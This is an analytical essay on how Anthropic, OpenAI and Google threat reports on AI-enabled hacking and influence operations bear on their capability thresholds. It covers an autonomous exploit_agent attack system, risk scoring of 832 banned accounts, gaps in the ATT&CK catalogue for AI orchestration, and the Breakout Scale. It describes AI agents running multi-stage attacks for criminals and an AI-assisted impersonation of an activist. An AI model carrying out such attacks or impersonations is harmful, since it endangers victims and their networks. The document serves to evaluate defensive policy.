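Anthropic has no cyber threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security writer, notes that the company's policy covers four threat models: misalignment, automated AI research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons production. The risk report has no chapter on hacking and no rating for it. Anthropic (2026) describes three revisions to its policy between April and May 2026, and none of the descriptions mentions a cyber threshold. A third-party summary, *Responsible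 Scaling Policy (RSP)*, does list cyber risks among the threat models that Anthropic assessed for the model Claude Mythos Preview. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can test a model's hacking skills without specifying in advance what result would require stronger safeguards.

| Company and level | What the model must be able to do | What a hacking case would need to show |
|---|---|---|
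| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up hacking | That AI ran the operation or found the flaws, and how well defended the targets were |
| OpenAI, Critical | Exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack | That the model did something of this kind with almost no human help |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Add expected harm at severe scale, compared with no generative AI | What the attackers could have done without AI, and how large the harm could become |
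| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | Nothing fixed in advance |

One argument for excluding hacking, as Anthropic does, is that it may not be catastrophic enough on its own to be grouped with biological weapons. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, acknowledges the argument but finds the exclusion "odd, even now", because cyber risk must be dealt with in practice. Anthropic's own decisions support the objection. It withheld its Mythos models from general release because of their hacking ability and gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software. It later released Fable 5, which has the same parameters as Mythos 5 but blocks more requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls this a release gate driven by offensive capability.

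Anthropic therefore acted much as a company with a cyber threshold would have, but outsiders cannot check the decision against a published rule or tell what further evidence would have changed the decision. Even if the September 2026 cases had been ten times worse, they would not have crossed any threshold in the policy, though Anthropic could have chosen to change its safeguards.

### Novel capabilities and autonomous attacks

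OpenAI's threat reports address a narrower question than Anthropic's. In October 2025, the company reported that threat actors were adding AI to old methods to work faster and were not gaining novel offensive capability from its models. An analyst can often judge novelty from the logs by comparing what the model supplied with what hackers already knew, but usually can't use them to estimate how much harm would have occurred without AI.

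OpenAI's finding about novel capabilities mentions neither the High nor the Critical threshold. Novelty is a good test for Critical, which concerns abilities that hackers have not had before, but a poor one for High, which partly concerns whether a model lets hackers work faster. If a criminal used a model to breach ten times as many companies with familiar methods, the model would have provided no novel capability but would have removed a bottleneck to scaling up hacking. The finding therefore doesn't show whether a model has reached the High threshold.

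"Novel" is also ambiguous, since a break-in that any professional could manage is new to someone who could not manage it last year. An analyst could avoid the confusion by recording separately whether the actor had done this before and whether anyone had.

Google's threat analysts use autonomy as their measure. In the subtitle of their November 2026 report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), they announce that activity by AI agents has crossed "a significant threshold". According to Mancini (2026), in *Google*, the analysts said that the threat had reached "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Google's safety framework has no such stage for hacking, although the word "threshold" sounds like a reference to it. The framework's Critical Capability Levels describe what a particular model could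 do, rather than what attackers have been seen to do, as Stage 5 does.

The main case in the report is a system that the analysts named exploit_agent. It studied security updates to popular software, worked out which flaws they fixed, and attacked computers that had not yet received those updates. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google believes this was the first attack that AI ran with no human involvement at any stage. That claim goes further than Mancini's description of Stage 5. Stage 5 may refer to the overall threat and Google's claim to a single operation, but a preparedness team would need to know which of the two had crossed the threshold.

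Otto does not mention Google's safety framework in his account of the findings, which would be hard to place in it. exploit_agent combined advanced commercial models with others that ran on the attackers' own machines. If several models from different makers shared the work, the attack doesn't show that any one of them reached Google's threshold. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google also did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the system usually succeeded or usually failed.

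The case has one advantage over Anthropic's. Researchers found exploit_agent on an exposed server, along with its code and stolen victim data, so they could see how the models worked together. No single AI company could have seen this from its own logs. If the researchers had also recorded which model performed each step and how often it succeeded, preparedness teams at several companies could have used the findings.

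Other figures in the report show why activity is a poor measure of capability. Google counted 22 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploited before the software's maker knew about them) in August 2026. Earlier in the year the count was 11 a month, and in 2025 it averaged eight a month. AI may have contributed to the rise, but the count includes flaws that people found. It also excludes flaws that makers had already fixed, which were the kind exploit_agent specialised in attacking. In October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Counting them all would have shown a sharp rise in exploits, although the number of usable ones barely increased.

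Google could still use its analysts' findings when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, because that decision takes into account past misuse and the capabilities of rival models. The discovery of exploit_agent shows that criminals want automated hacking, which is a reason to tighten safeguards on Gemini. But it also shows that they can already do some of it with other models, which could make Google's own contribution look smaller. A threat report would have to identify the models involved before Google could weigh these two points.

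### Old models and new decisions

The 2026 cases are also limited because they involve weaker models than the ones that year's difficult decisions concerned. Every hacking operation in Anthropic's September report used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. The difficult decisions were about models such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April, and Astra, which OpenAI concluded in September had reached the Critical level before it had any public users.

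Part of this delay is unavoidable. A company has to release a model before criminals can adopt it, and they then need time to build it into their methods. Investigators have to notice the activity, reconstruct it, warn victims and decide what they can safely publish. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the oldest were about nine months old at publication. Some attackers have also become faster. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a campaign from earlier in 2026 that attackers planned, built and carried out with AI agents in under six hours. Six weeks would be a short time for an investigator to write up that case, but a new model could appear before the write-up was finished.

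Faster reporting would not solve the problem entirely, because a company that waits for misuse of its strongest model has already released it.

Cases involving older models still show attackers' intent and working methods, which laboratory tests cannot. For example, after stealing access keys from an AI supplier, the group GTG-50020 attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. These attempts show that at least one criminal group wanted a stronger model badly enough to mount a campaign to get it, though they are not evidence of the unreleased model's abilities. A company deciding how well to guard such a model should take that motivation into account.

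Hackers have built systems that divide a campaign among agents, save notes between sessions and pass results from one step to another. Much of this software can probably run on a newer model with few changes, so a tester who gives a new model only simple tools may underestimate what an experienced group could do with it within days of release. The test would be more realistic if it copied the structure of real criminal systems, with their dangerous details removed.

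Success with an older model can also provide a lower bound on a newer model's capabilities. Capability thresholds concern what a model can do before safeguards limit it. If Opus had run an entire operation against well-defended targets, a stronger successor could almost certainly do the same without its safeguards, and a preparedness team would have good reason to treat the successor as having crossed OpenAI's High threshold. But failure by an older model, or by a clumsy user of it, is weak evidence of what the next model can't do.

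The share of work done by people rather than AI is the figure most likely to go out of date. In GTG-1002, people had to check results partly because Claude invented some of them, and a more reliable model would reduce that work. In the September cases, people kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from what they stole. Anthropic describes these as the decisions that mattered most to the attackers, who might keep making them however good the model became. If case files recorded why a person stepped in each time, analysts could distinguish the model's limits from the attacker's preferences.

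Preparedness teams could also turn past cases into tests. They could rebuild an operation's main tasks on an isolated network and give them to the model the hackers used, the new model and the best rival model. Skilled people with ordinary tools would attempt the same tasks without AI. Running these tests before the new model's release would provide the comparison that the case studies lack. The older model's score would also help check the test. If Opus failed at tasks it had completed for ShinyHunters, either the test would be too hard or the testers would be using the model badly.

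## Anthropic's risk scores for 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's threat reports describe hacking cases that the company chose because they were unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a wider sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The three Anthropic researchers recorded every account in the same format and gave each a risk score out of 100, so an analyst can compare hundreds of cases at once. But the score measures how concerning an account is rather than what a model can do, which is what a capability threshold depends on.

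### Turning case summaries into codes

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat-intelligence team. It banned other accounts for hacking in the same year, but Guru and colleagues kept only those they knew enough about to analyse in detail. They summarised what each account had done, picked out the hacking methods in each summary, and matched them to entries in the ATT&CK catalogue.

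MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK so that security staff can describe break-ins in the same terms. MITRE (2026) calls it a knowledge base "grounded in real-world observations". The catalogue has three levels. A tactic is a goal, such as stealing passwords or avoiding detection. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of it. Each technique has a number. T1587 is "Develop Capabilities", and its sub-technique T1587.001 is writing malware. Rees warns in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study aid, that attackers don't strictly follow the tactics in order, since they skip some and return to others.

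The 832 summaries yielded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics then in the catalogue. Accounts averaged 16.7 observations each, and the median account used 16 distinct techniques. Because these figures are so close, an observation seems to mean roughly that an account used a given technique. If so, someone who asked Claude for one malicious script and someone who asked for 500 would look the same under T1587.001.

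The codes, and therefore the number of techniques counted, also depend partly on what the coder knew. Guru and colleagues found 30 techniques in GTG-1002, the Chinese state-linked espionage campaign, including logging in to other machines remotely, exploiting remote services and archiving stolen data. MITRE's entry for the campaign has 26 codes, but none for these three techniques. Anthropic had the logs and MITRE presumably worked from public accounts, so both lists may be reasonable.

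Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. 560 accounts (67%) used it to develop malware, and 84% used at least one technique for evading defences. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Attacks on cloud systems were also rare, although they are common in real intrusions and appear in several of Anthropic's later case studies. Hackers may have done this work by hand or with other models, or Anthropic may have known too little about such accounts to include them.

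### How Anthropic calculates the score

Guru and colleagues call their score the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. It has three components.

| Component | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the actor's intent is, how skilled the actor seems, what threat intelligence indicates, and how the account avoids detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How capable the model is of enabling the requested harm, and how risky the interface is |
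| Impact | 0–30 | Scores from safety classifiers, and investigators' assessment of the actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

"Vulnerability" here refers to the model's contribution, though the word usually means a weakness in the victim's defences. Anthropic's programming interface and its Claude Code tool get the most interface points because users can automate actions through them. Claude grades the actor's technical skill, which is part of the threat component, from the prompts and tools used. The total places each account in a low, medium, high or critical tier, but Guru and colleagues don't state the cutoffs between tiers.

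Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. This reflects the fact that an attack lacking an essential ingredient will fail. Guru and colleagues add the components instead, because they want to find the cases that deserve defenders' attention, including those where one component is absent or unclear. For example, an actor might use Claude to write working malware that has no known victim yet. Multiplication would give that case a score of zero when a warning would be most useful.

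Their other example involves real help without malicious intent. An inexperienced user experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. The table below compares this user with a skilled criminal who gets little from the model. All the points are invented. The multiplied score treats each component as a fraction of its maximum:

*added score = T + V + I*

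*multiplied score = 100 × (T ÷ 35) × (V ÷ 35) × (I ÷ 30)*

| | Accidental exploit | Skilled criminal, little help |
|---|---|---|
| Threat (T) | 0 | 33 |
| Vulnerability (V) | 32 | 7 |
| Impact (I) | 18 | 10 |
| Added score | 50 | 50 |
| Multiplied score | 0 | 6 |

For a preparedness team, the accidental exploit is much more important than the criminal's case. The user's motives don't change what the model can do, and a malicious beginner could have received the same help. Multiplying the component scores would have hidden the accidental exploit completely. Adding them keeps it visible but gives both cases the same total, so the totals alone don't distinguish the two. The team would need all three component scores, especially the one for the model's contribution.

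Even that component does not measure uplift, because Anthropic doesn't subtract what the actor could have done without Claude. A model that writes a common type of malware very well could score many points even if the same malware were free to download.

ARiES gives more skilled actors higher scores, which makes sense for defenders because experts are dangerous, but it can also make the scores less useful for judging thresholds. If a model gave a novice and an expert identical help, the expert's case would score higher even though the novice's would be stronger evidence for a threshold about people with basic training.

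### Why scores rose during the year

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second six months. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes this increase as consistent with AI helping to make attackers more dangerous.

Chance is unlikely to explain the rise of 23 percentage points. If each half contained 416 accounts, the margin of error on that rise would be about seven points either way. A change in the kinds of accounts Anthropic caught is much harder to rule out, and Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed.

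Suppose 1,000 riskier accounts (medium risk or higher) and 2,000 low-risk ones were active in each half, and Anthropic at first caught and documented 10% of both groups. The sample would contain 100 riskier accounts and 200 low-risk ones, so the riskier share would be 33%. If Anthropic then caught and documented 25% of the riskier accounts and still 10% of the others, the sample would contain 250 and 200, and the riskier share would be 56%. These counts and catch rates are invented, but the 2.5-fold difference between the two catch rates follows from the published percentages. If Anthropic became about 2.5 times better at finding and documenting riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones, the whole rise could have occurred without any change among hackers.

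This explanation is more plausible because the accounts were chosen for how much detail was available about them. Investigators probably learn most about the accounts that worry them, so a larger or more experienced team could add detailed, high-scoring cases to the sample.

The scoring may also have changed over time. The impact component includes scores from safety classifiers, which Anthropic updates, and Claude grades technical skill. Guru and colleagues don't say whether the same versions of the classifiers and of Claude scored every account. But they used version 18 of ATT&CK throughout, which makes the technique counts easier to compare. MITRE's *Version History* dates version 18 to 28 October 2025, so the researchers must have coded the earliest bans months afterward.

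A modest increase in the scores can also cause a jump in the share above a cut-off. Assuming the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about six points would raise the share from 33% to 56%. The average scores for each half of the year would show how much the scores rose, but Guru and colleagues report only the average for the whole year, 46.8.

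The techniques changed less than the scores did, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves. Searching a victim's network for accounts became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while developing capabilities, mostly malware, fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues call this a subtle shift towards work inside networks, and attribute the growth in risk to activities such as lateral movement and stealing stored passwords. Lateral movement alone cannot explain that growth, because only 54 accounts used Claude for it in the entire year, while about 94 more accounts scored medium risk or higher in the second half than in the first, with 416 accounts in each half.

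*Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, interprets the fall in phishing as a sign that attackers have moved on to more significant uses of AI. They may have done so, or they may have moved their phishing to a cheaper model with weaker safeguards.

The increase is good evidence that the accounts Anthropic was banning had become more worrying by early 2026. It is weaker evidence that hackers in general had become more dangerous, and it provides little evidence about any particular model, because Guru and colleagues do not break the scores down by model. A breakdown would let readers compare users of old and new models over the same months.

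Future scores will be even harder to interpret because Anthropic used the study to expand its detectors for techniques associated with high scores. Its next sample will probably contain more of those techniques even if hackers don't change their behavior.

### Skill was a poor guide to the rest of the score

Guru and colleagues subtracted the points for technical skill from each account's total score and compared the skill grade with the remainder. The correlation was 0.28, which means differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques an account used was about as weakly correlated with its score (0.27). According to Anthropic, the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

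Anthropic concludes that AI can now do technical work that less skilled attackers could not do themselves. Mishcon de Reya goes further, saying that actors who would once have been opportunists can now operate at the level of far more capable adversaries.

A low correlation could have other causes. Claude judged skill from conversations in which it was also supplying some of the expertise, so it may often have misjudged the person. Random errors in the skill grade would weaken its correlation with other measures. If half of the grade's variation were error, for example, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.28. The sample may also lack the most skilled hackers, which would usually lower the correlation too. Mishcon de Reya notes that these hackers may use other companies' models or open ones to avoid being watched.

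Guru and colleagues have no figure for how closely skill and danger were correlated before hackers had AI. AI may have weakened a link that was strong in 2020, or the correlation may never have been high, given that plenty of damaging break-ins in the past involved little more than a stolen password. The correlation of 0.28 is a good reason for security staff to stop using apparent skill as a shortcut for risk, but it does not show how much AI helped anyone.

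Lateral movement, or moving through a victim's network, was the best marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, almost ten points above the overall mean. This link is useful for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but it is partly circular as evidence about risk, because an investigator who sees lateral movement will naturally assign more points for impact. Guru and colleagues guarded against this circularity when they tested skill, but they report no similar check for lateral movement.

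None of these comparisons includes how often attacks succeeded, and Guru and colleagues say the scores do not predict success. An account used to obtain a broken exploit for an ambitious attack could therefore score higher than one used in a successful theft from a small business.

Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which used 11 months of the same data, comes closest to a comparison with a world without AI. theCUBE Research reports that most of the malware work involved well-known techniques with many public examples, and that fewer than 2.5% of observations involved techniques with few examples. This suggests that Claude rarely gave hackers anything new. They may still have needed help to use the public examples, and whether they did matters more for a threshold like OpenAI's High level, where removing a bottleneck is enough.

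### GTG-1002 and the gap in the catalogue

GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, about twice the median, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar profile, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. According to Guru and colleagues, the campaign stood out because of the software its operators had built around Claude, which let the model run hacking tools, read the results and choose the next step without waiting for a person.

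This account convincingly explains why the campaign was unusual, but it explains the score less well. None of the three components scores autonomy separately. The closest is the risk of the interface, but GTG-1002 used Claude Code, as did 80% of the accounts in the study. The operators were also suspected of working for a state and broke into government targets, and both would raise the score even if people had typed every command.

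Because GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100, a later campaign could not score higher even if it were faster, more autonomous and more destructive. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that GTG-1002's way of operating had since spread to every class of hacker it investigated.

Guru and colleagues could find an ATT&CK code for every individual action in their data, but not for the way an AI agent joined those actions together. This is because ATT&CK lists attackers' individual actions, and a network scan gets the same code whether a person or an AI starts it. The list doesn't cover the choices an attacker makes between actions, such as deciding to scan, interpreting the result and switching to a weaker machine. MITRE also bases its entries on real attacks, and before 2025 it had few examples of AI making such choices.

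MITRE's entry for GTG-1002 illustrates the problem. It describes AI agents working with minimal human involvement, but most of its codes are ordinary ones for scanning, stealing passwords and collecting data. One of the few that mention AI, "Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence", records that the attackers obtained access to Claude Code. The same code would apply to someone who used the tool to fix a single line of malware. Software searching a database of these codes could not distinguish that person from GTG-1002.

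Another MITRE catalogue, ATLAS, doesn't fill the gap because, as MITRE describes it, it covers attacks that target AI systems. In GTG-1002, the AI was mainly the attackers' tool.

Anthropic asked for new ATT&CK categories that cut across the existing techniques and describe agentic, autonomous and decision-making behaviour. In June 2026 it said it was in discussions with MITRE. With such categories, an analyst could record that one agent had carried out the scan, the break-in and the theft as a single chain, and whether a person had approved any of the steps.

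MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describe version 19 of the catalogue, which came out five weeks before Anthropic's study and split the defence evasion tactic into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". Defence evasion was the largest category in the study, so anyone comparing its results with newer data will have to recode them. Hermes Codex, a security website, reports that version 19 also added techniques and campaigns that document attackers' use of AI.

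Version 20 followed on 13 October. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month list more coverage of AI among the main changes, including a campaign in which attackers used AI to breach Mexican government infrastructure. The new entries that Rees marks include direct and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates an AI system through the text it receives. These are again individual actions, and MITRE's summary of the release does not mention a category for orchestration. The number of tactics for attacks on company networks stayed at 15.

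Without waiting for MITRE, a developer could add a few fields of its own beside the ATT&CK codes, such as the longest run of steps the AI completed without a person, who chose the target, and who decided what to do after a failure. If several developers used the same fields, they could compare cases before any official category existed.

### What a preparedness team would have to add

Anthropic has used the scores to improve its safeguards, which is their best use. The company has no capability threshold for hacking, so OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity is a better test of what else the record would need to include to provide evidence about a threshold.

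One way to reach that level is to automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, but an ARiES total does not show how much of an operation ran without people or how well the victim was defended. A team would also need to know which model the actor used and which requests that model refused, since an account active for several months may have switched models.

For each main step, an investigator could also record whether the model's output worked immediately, worked after a person corrected it, or failed. If Claude wrote an exploit that the hacker had to rebuild by hand, that would be evidence of a limit on Claude's ability, even though the hacker's intent and the eventual damage might raise the risk score.

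The comparison without AI would take the most work to add. A team could not reconstruct all 832 cases, but it could pick 40 at random from each risk tier, or use every case in tiers with fewer, and remove the details of what Claude contributed. Experienced hackers could then estimate how likely each actor would have been to finish the same work with ordinary tools, and how long it would have taken. These estimates would be rough, so two people should judge each case to show how often they disagree. If high-scoring accounts had gained no more from Claude than low-scoring ones, the team would know not to use the total score as a measure of uplift.

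Anthropic could search the data it already has for accounts with a low skill grade, a high score for the model's contribution and signs that the result worked. These cases are the most likely to show a model supplying ability that the user lacked. There might be only a dozen, few enough for a preparedness team to read the full conversations.

To compare scores over time, Anthropic would also need to keep its scoring consistent. It could rescore the same 100 old case files whenever it changed a classifier, the version of Claude that grades skill, or its instructions to investigators. If the average for those files rose from 45 to 50, the change in scoring would probably account for five points of any rise among new accounts.

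## Influence operations, which have a severity scale but often no threshold

An influence operation is an attempt to sway public opinion or a political outcome by people who hide their identity or intentions. Anthropic devised its own risk score for accounts used for hacking, but it and OpenAI both grade influence operations on the public Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation's material has spread. Sharing a scale makes cases easier to compare, but spread is weak evidence of what a model can do. OpenAI also has no capability threshold for persuasion, so even a serious case could not be evidence that a model had crossed one.

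### Six categories of spread

Ben Nimmo published the Breakout Scale in 2020 through the Brookings Institution, a US research organisation, while he was director of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyses social media. He is now principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). Investigators seldom know what an operation's organisers hoped to achieve, so Nimmo based the scale on evidence that others can check as soon as a post appears. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* sets out its six categories.

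| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

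Read literally, the scale puts an operation in the top category if it calls for violence, even if nobody sees the call. Otherwise, the score depends on how far the operation spreads and what results.

Two cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) show how analysts apply the scale. In one, which OpenAI named "No Bell", a ChatGPT user who was probably in Russia wrote posts and long articles about African politics. One article proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user said was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. The operation did poorly on social media, where one of its Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none. But African news websites published its articles, many of them under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar who probably does not exist. OpenAI placed No Bell at the low end of Category Four because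 of those articles.

The other operation, "Fish Food", supplied posts to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and to accounts with no declared link to Rybar. OpenAI found no mainstream news outlet repeating the material, so it placed Fish Food at the top of Category Three. No Bell scored higher despite its tiny social media following. This fits Nimmo's purpose, since a news site can make propaganda look credible to people who would never follow a propagandist. But the score doesn't reliably indicate audience size, because a regional website and a national broadcaster can both put an operation in Category Four.

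Analysts also apply the definitions unevenly. Anthropic put a fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence of a wider audience. It put a Malaysian network of about 1,000 fake accounts in Category Two on similar evidence. It put a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that broadcast daily on Radio Lengo Songo in Category Four. Investigators cited by Anthropic say the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station. Using a friendly station is different from persuading an independent one to repeat a story, though local news outlets also carried the material.

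### What the model contributed

The Breakout Scale has no field for the model's contribution, but one batch of Fish Food posts suggests that differences in reach can depend more on the accounts than on the model. A user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and the least popular had 57. The same model wrote both, so its ability cannot explain the roughly 2,600-fold difference. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the accounts' follower counts, which were more than 600,000 and 827.

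This comparison does not measure uplift, because ChatGPT wrote all six tweets. A better test would compare ChatGPT's posts with posts from the same account that it did not write. Some of the Fish Food accounts apparently published both kinds, so an investigator could run a rough version of this test, although another model may have written some of the others. The investigator would also need to estimate how much time ChatGPT saved, since an operator might care more about producing 50 posts an hour than about making each one more persuasive.

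Other cases show that the score reveals little about the model's role. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign called "Tech and Tariffs". OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign that promoted a supposed research body, the International Burke Institute. The table adds two of Anthropic's cases.

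| Operation | Category | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs | One | Wrote short comments and drew political cartoons |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | Two | Copied the activist's writing style and talked with his contacts |
| International Burke Institute | Three, lower end | Wrote posts promoting articles that mostly came from elsewhere |
| Fish Food | Three, top end | Wrote batches of comments and edited proposals for clients |
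| No Bell | Four, low end | Wrote long articles and social media posts |
| Central African radio operation | Four | Turned supplied talking points into scripts, posts and staff contracts |

The impersonation case has one of the lowest scores, although Claude did more than write propaganda for others to post. The operators, whom Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts and then hold live political conversations in his name. His contacts apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also compiled profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest histories. An operation like this could seriously harm a few dozen people without spreading beyond its own channels.

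The scale is also a poor fit for harassment. In the OpenAI case, the user from Chinese law enforcement described a programme of "cyber special operations" that included impersonating US immigration officials to warn a dissident and forging court documents. According to one status report, the programme made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI did not score the programme. Its low engagement would suggest a low score, but the user also claimed that harassment had driven some dissidents to give up their activity. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a similar criticism, that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but has limits with others.

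Unlike most enforcement records, that case includes evidence of what the actor did without the model. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The operators had gone ahead without ChatGPT's planning help, so they did not need it, although nobody can tell whether it would have improved the result. The memes OpenAI found had almost no audience, and the most popular one on the art site Pixiv had 108 views.

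### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, covered persuasion. OpenAI's February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments still listed persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and model autonomy (OpenAI, 2025). The old Critical level, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, required content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests. None of the operations above shows persuasion close to that level.

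Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, dated 15 April 2025, removed persuasion from the tracked categories. OpenAI did not move it to the Research Categories, which cover risks that need more study before it can set thresholds. It argued that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and mentioned its work on standards for tracing the origin of content. It also said the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI now relies on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

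OpenAI has since returned to the subject in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written to comply with Californian and European law. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk and names influence operations as an example. It was online by July 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies. The framework has three capability tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and suggests that "system level mitigations", such as monitoring after release, may suit these risks better than testing models beforehand.

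### Google's threshold for manipulation

The April 2026 version of Google's framework does include a threshold, also labelled exploratory. A model reaches "Harmful manipulation level 1" if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified. The change must also be reasonably likely to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The framework does not name the high-stakes contexts.

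The wording about interactions excludes much of what investigators find. Someone who reads a planted article or a tweet has not interacted with the model that wrote it. The impersonation of the Iranian activist is much closer to Google's definition because Claude took part in the conversations. To meet the definition, the case file would still need evidence that people changed their minds or behaviour, and that the same method could cause severe harm if many people used it.

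### No Bell under both frameworks

OpenAI investigated No Bell after a lead from Meta, banned the account and published the case. Its Preparedness Framework would require nothing more, because it has no persuasion threshold to compare the case with. The company reviews its tracked categories periodically, or when it learns something significant, so a severe enough case could in principle contribute to persuasion becoming a tracked category again.

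No Bell would be a weak argument for that. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. There is no clear path from these articles to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Propagandists could also invent an expert and place articles before they had language models. The best argument that the risk is "net new" would be cost, since OpenAI's definition includes outcomes that were previously impossible at that price. A case file could support this argument if it recorded how many staff No Bell had and how many articles they produced, and estimated how many the same staff would have produced without AI. OpenAI found 53 articles under Godsin's name but does not say how many ChatGPT wrote.

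Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI could count No Bell as a finding from its post-release monitoring. The case could lead to better detection, but the framework has no tiers of manipulation risk, so the case could not move a model from one tier to the next.

Google could apply its own framework to No Bell, because the user also seems to have used Gemini, Google's model, to make an image for a Facebook page about Kenya. Google could include the case in its monitoring after release and use it when assessing Gemini's risks. But the case does not show Gemini reaching the manipulation threshold, because an image on a Facebook page is not an interaction with the model, nobody measured a change in beliefs, and the harm was far from severe. Google has no Tracked Capability Level for manipulation, a lower threshold that might cover a less serious case.

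A higher score would barely change this. If a presidential candidate had repeated a Godsin article, No Bell would have risen to Category Five, but Gemini's contribution would still have been one picture. But once a model has reached the threshold, Google considers how often related misuse has occurred and how severe it was, so a record of successful operations could justify stronger safeguards. Breakout Scale scores would then be useful if investigators also recorded which models each operation used.

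### Enforcement or a threshold

OpenAI's case for leaving influence operations to enforcement is fairly strong for bulk posts and planted articles. The Fish Food tweets suggest that distribution matters more than the model's writing, and a test before release cannot show who will post the text or how many followers they will have. Anthropic reports that most of the influence content it found drew little or no authentic engagement, and that the widest reach came through state broadcasters. A company can close an account or warn a social media platform within days, without deciding whether its model has crossed a threshold. Google's reasoning also supports relying on enforcement. The company recommends against security measures that would greatly slow innovation, because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

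But slow harm can still be hard to reverse. If an operation changed the result of an election, exposing it a month later might not undo the result. Such harm is also hard to convert into deaths or dollars, so a definition of severe harm based on those two measures may exclude it however strong the evidence is. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal of persuasion when OpenAI published the new version. thezvi accepts that persuasion partly needs a response from society but argues that OpenAI is still responsible for its models.

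The lack of a threshold also affects what investigators have reason to record. OpenAI can publish a Category One case in June and a Category Three case in August, but neither of its frameworks specifies how many cases, or how severe, would lead it to retest a model's persuasive ability. Evidence can therefore accumulate for years without anyone having to make a decision about the model. If no decision depends on the model's contribution, an investigator with limited time will reasonably focus on identifying the operators and closing their accounts.

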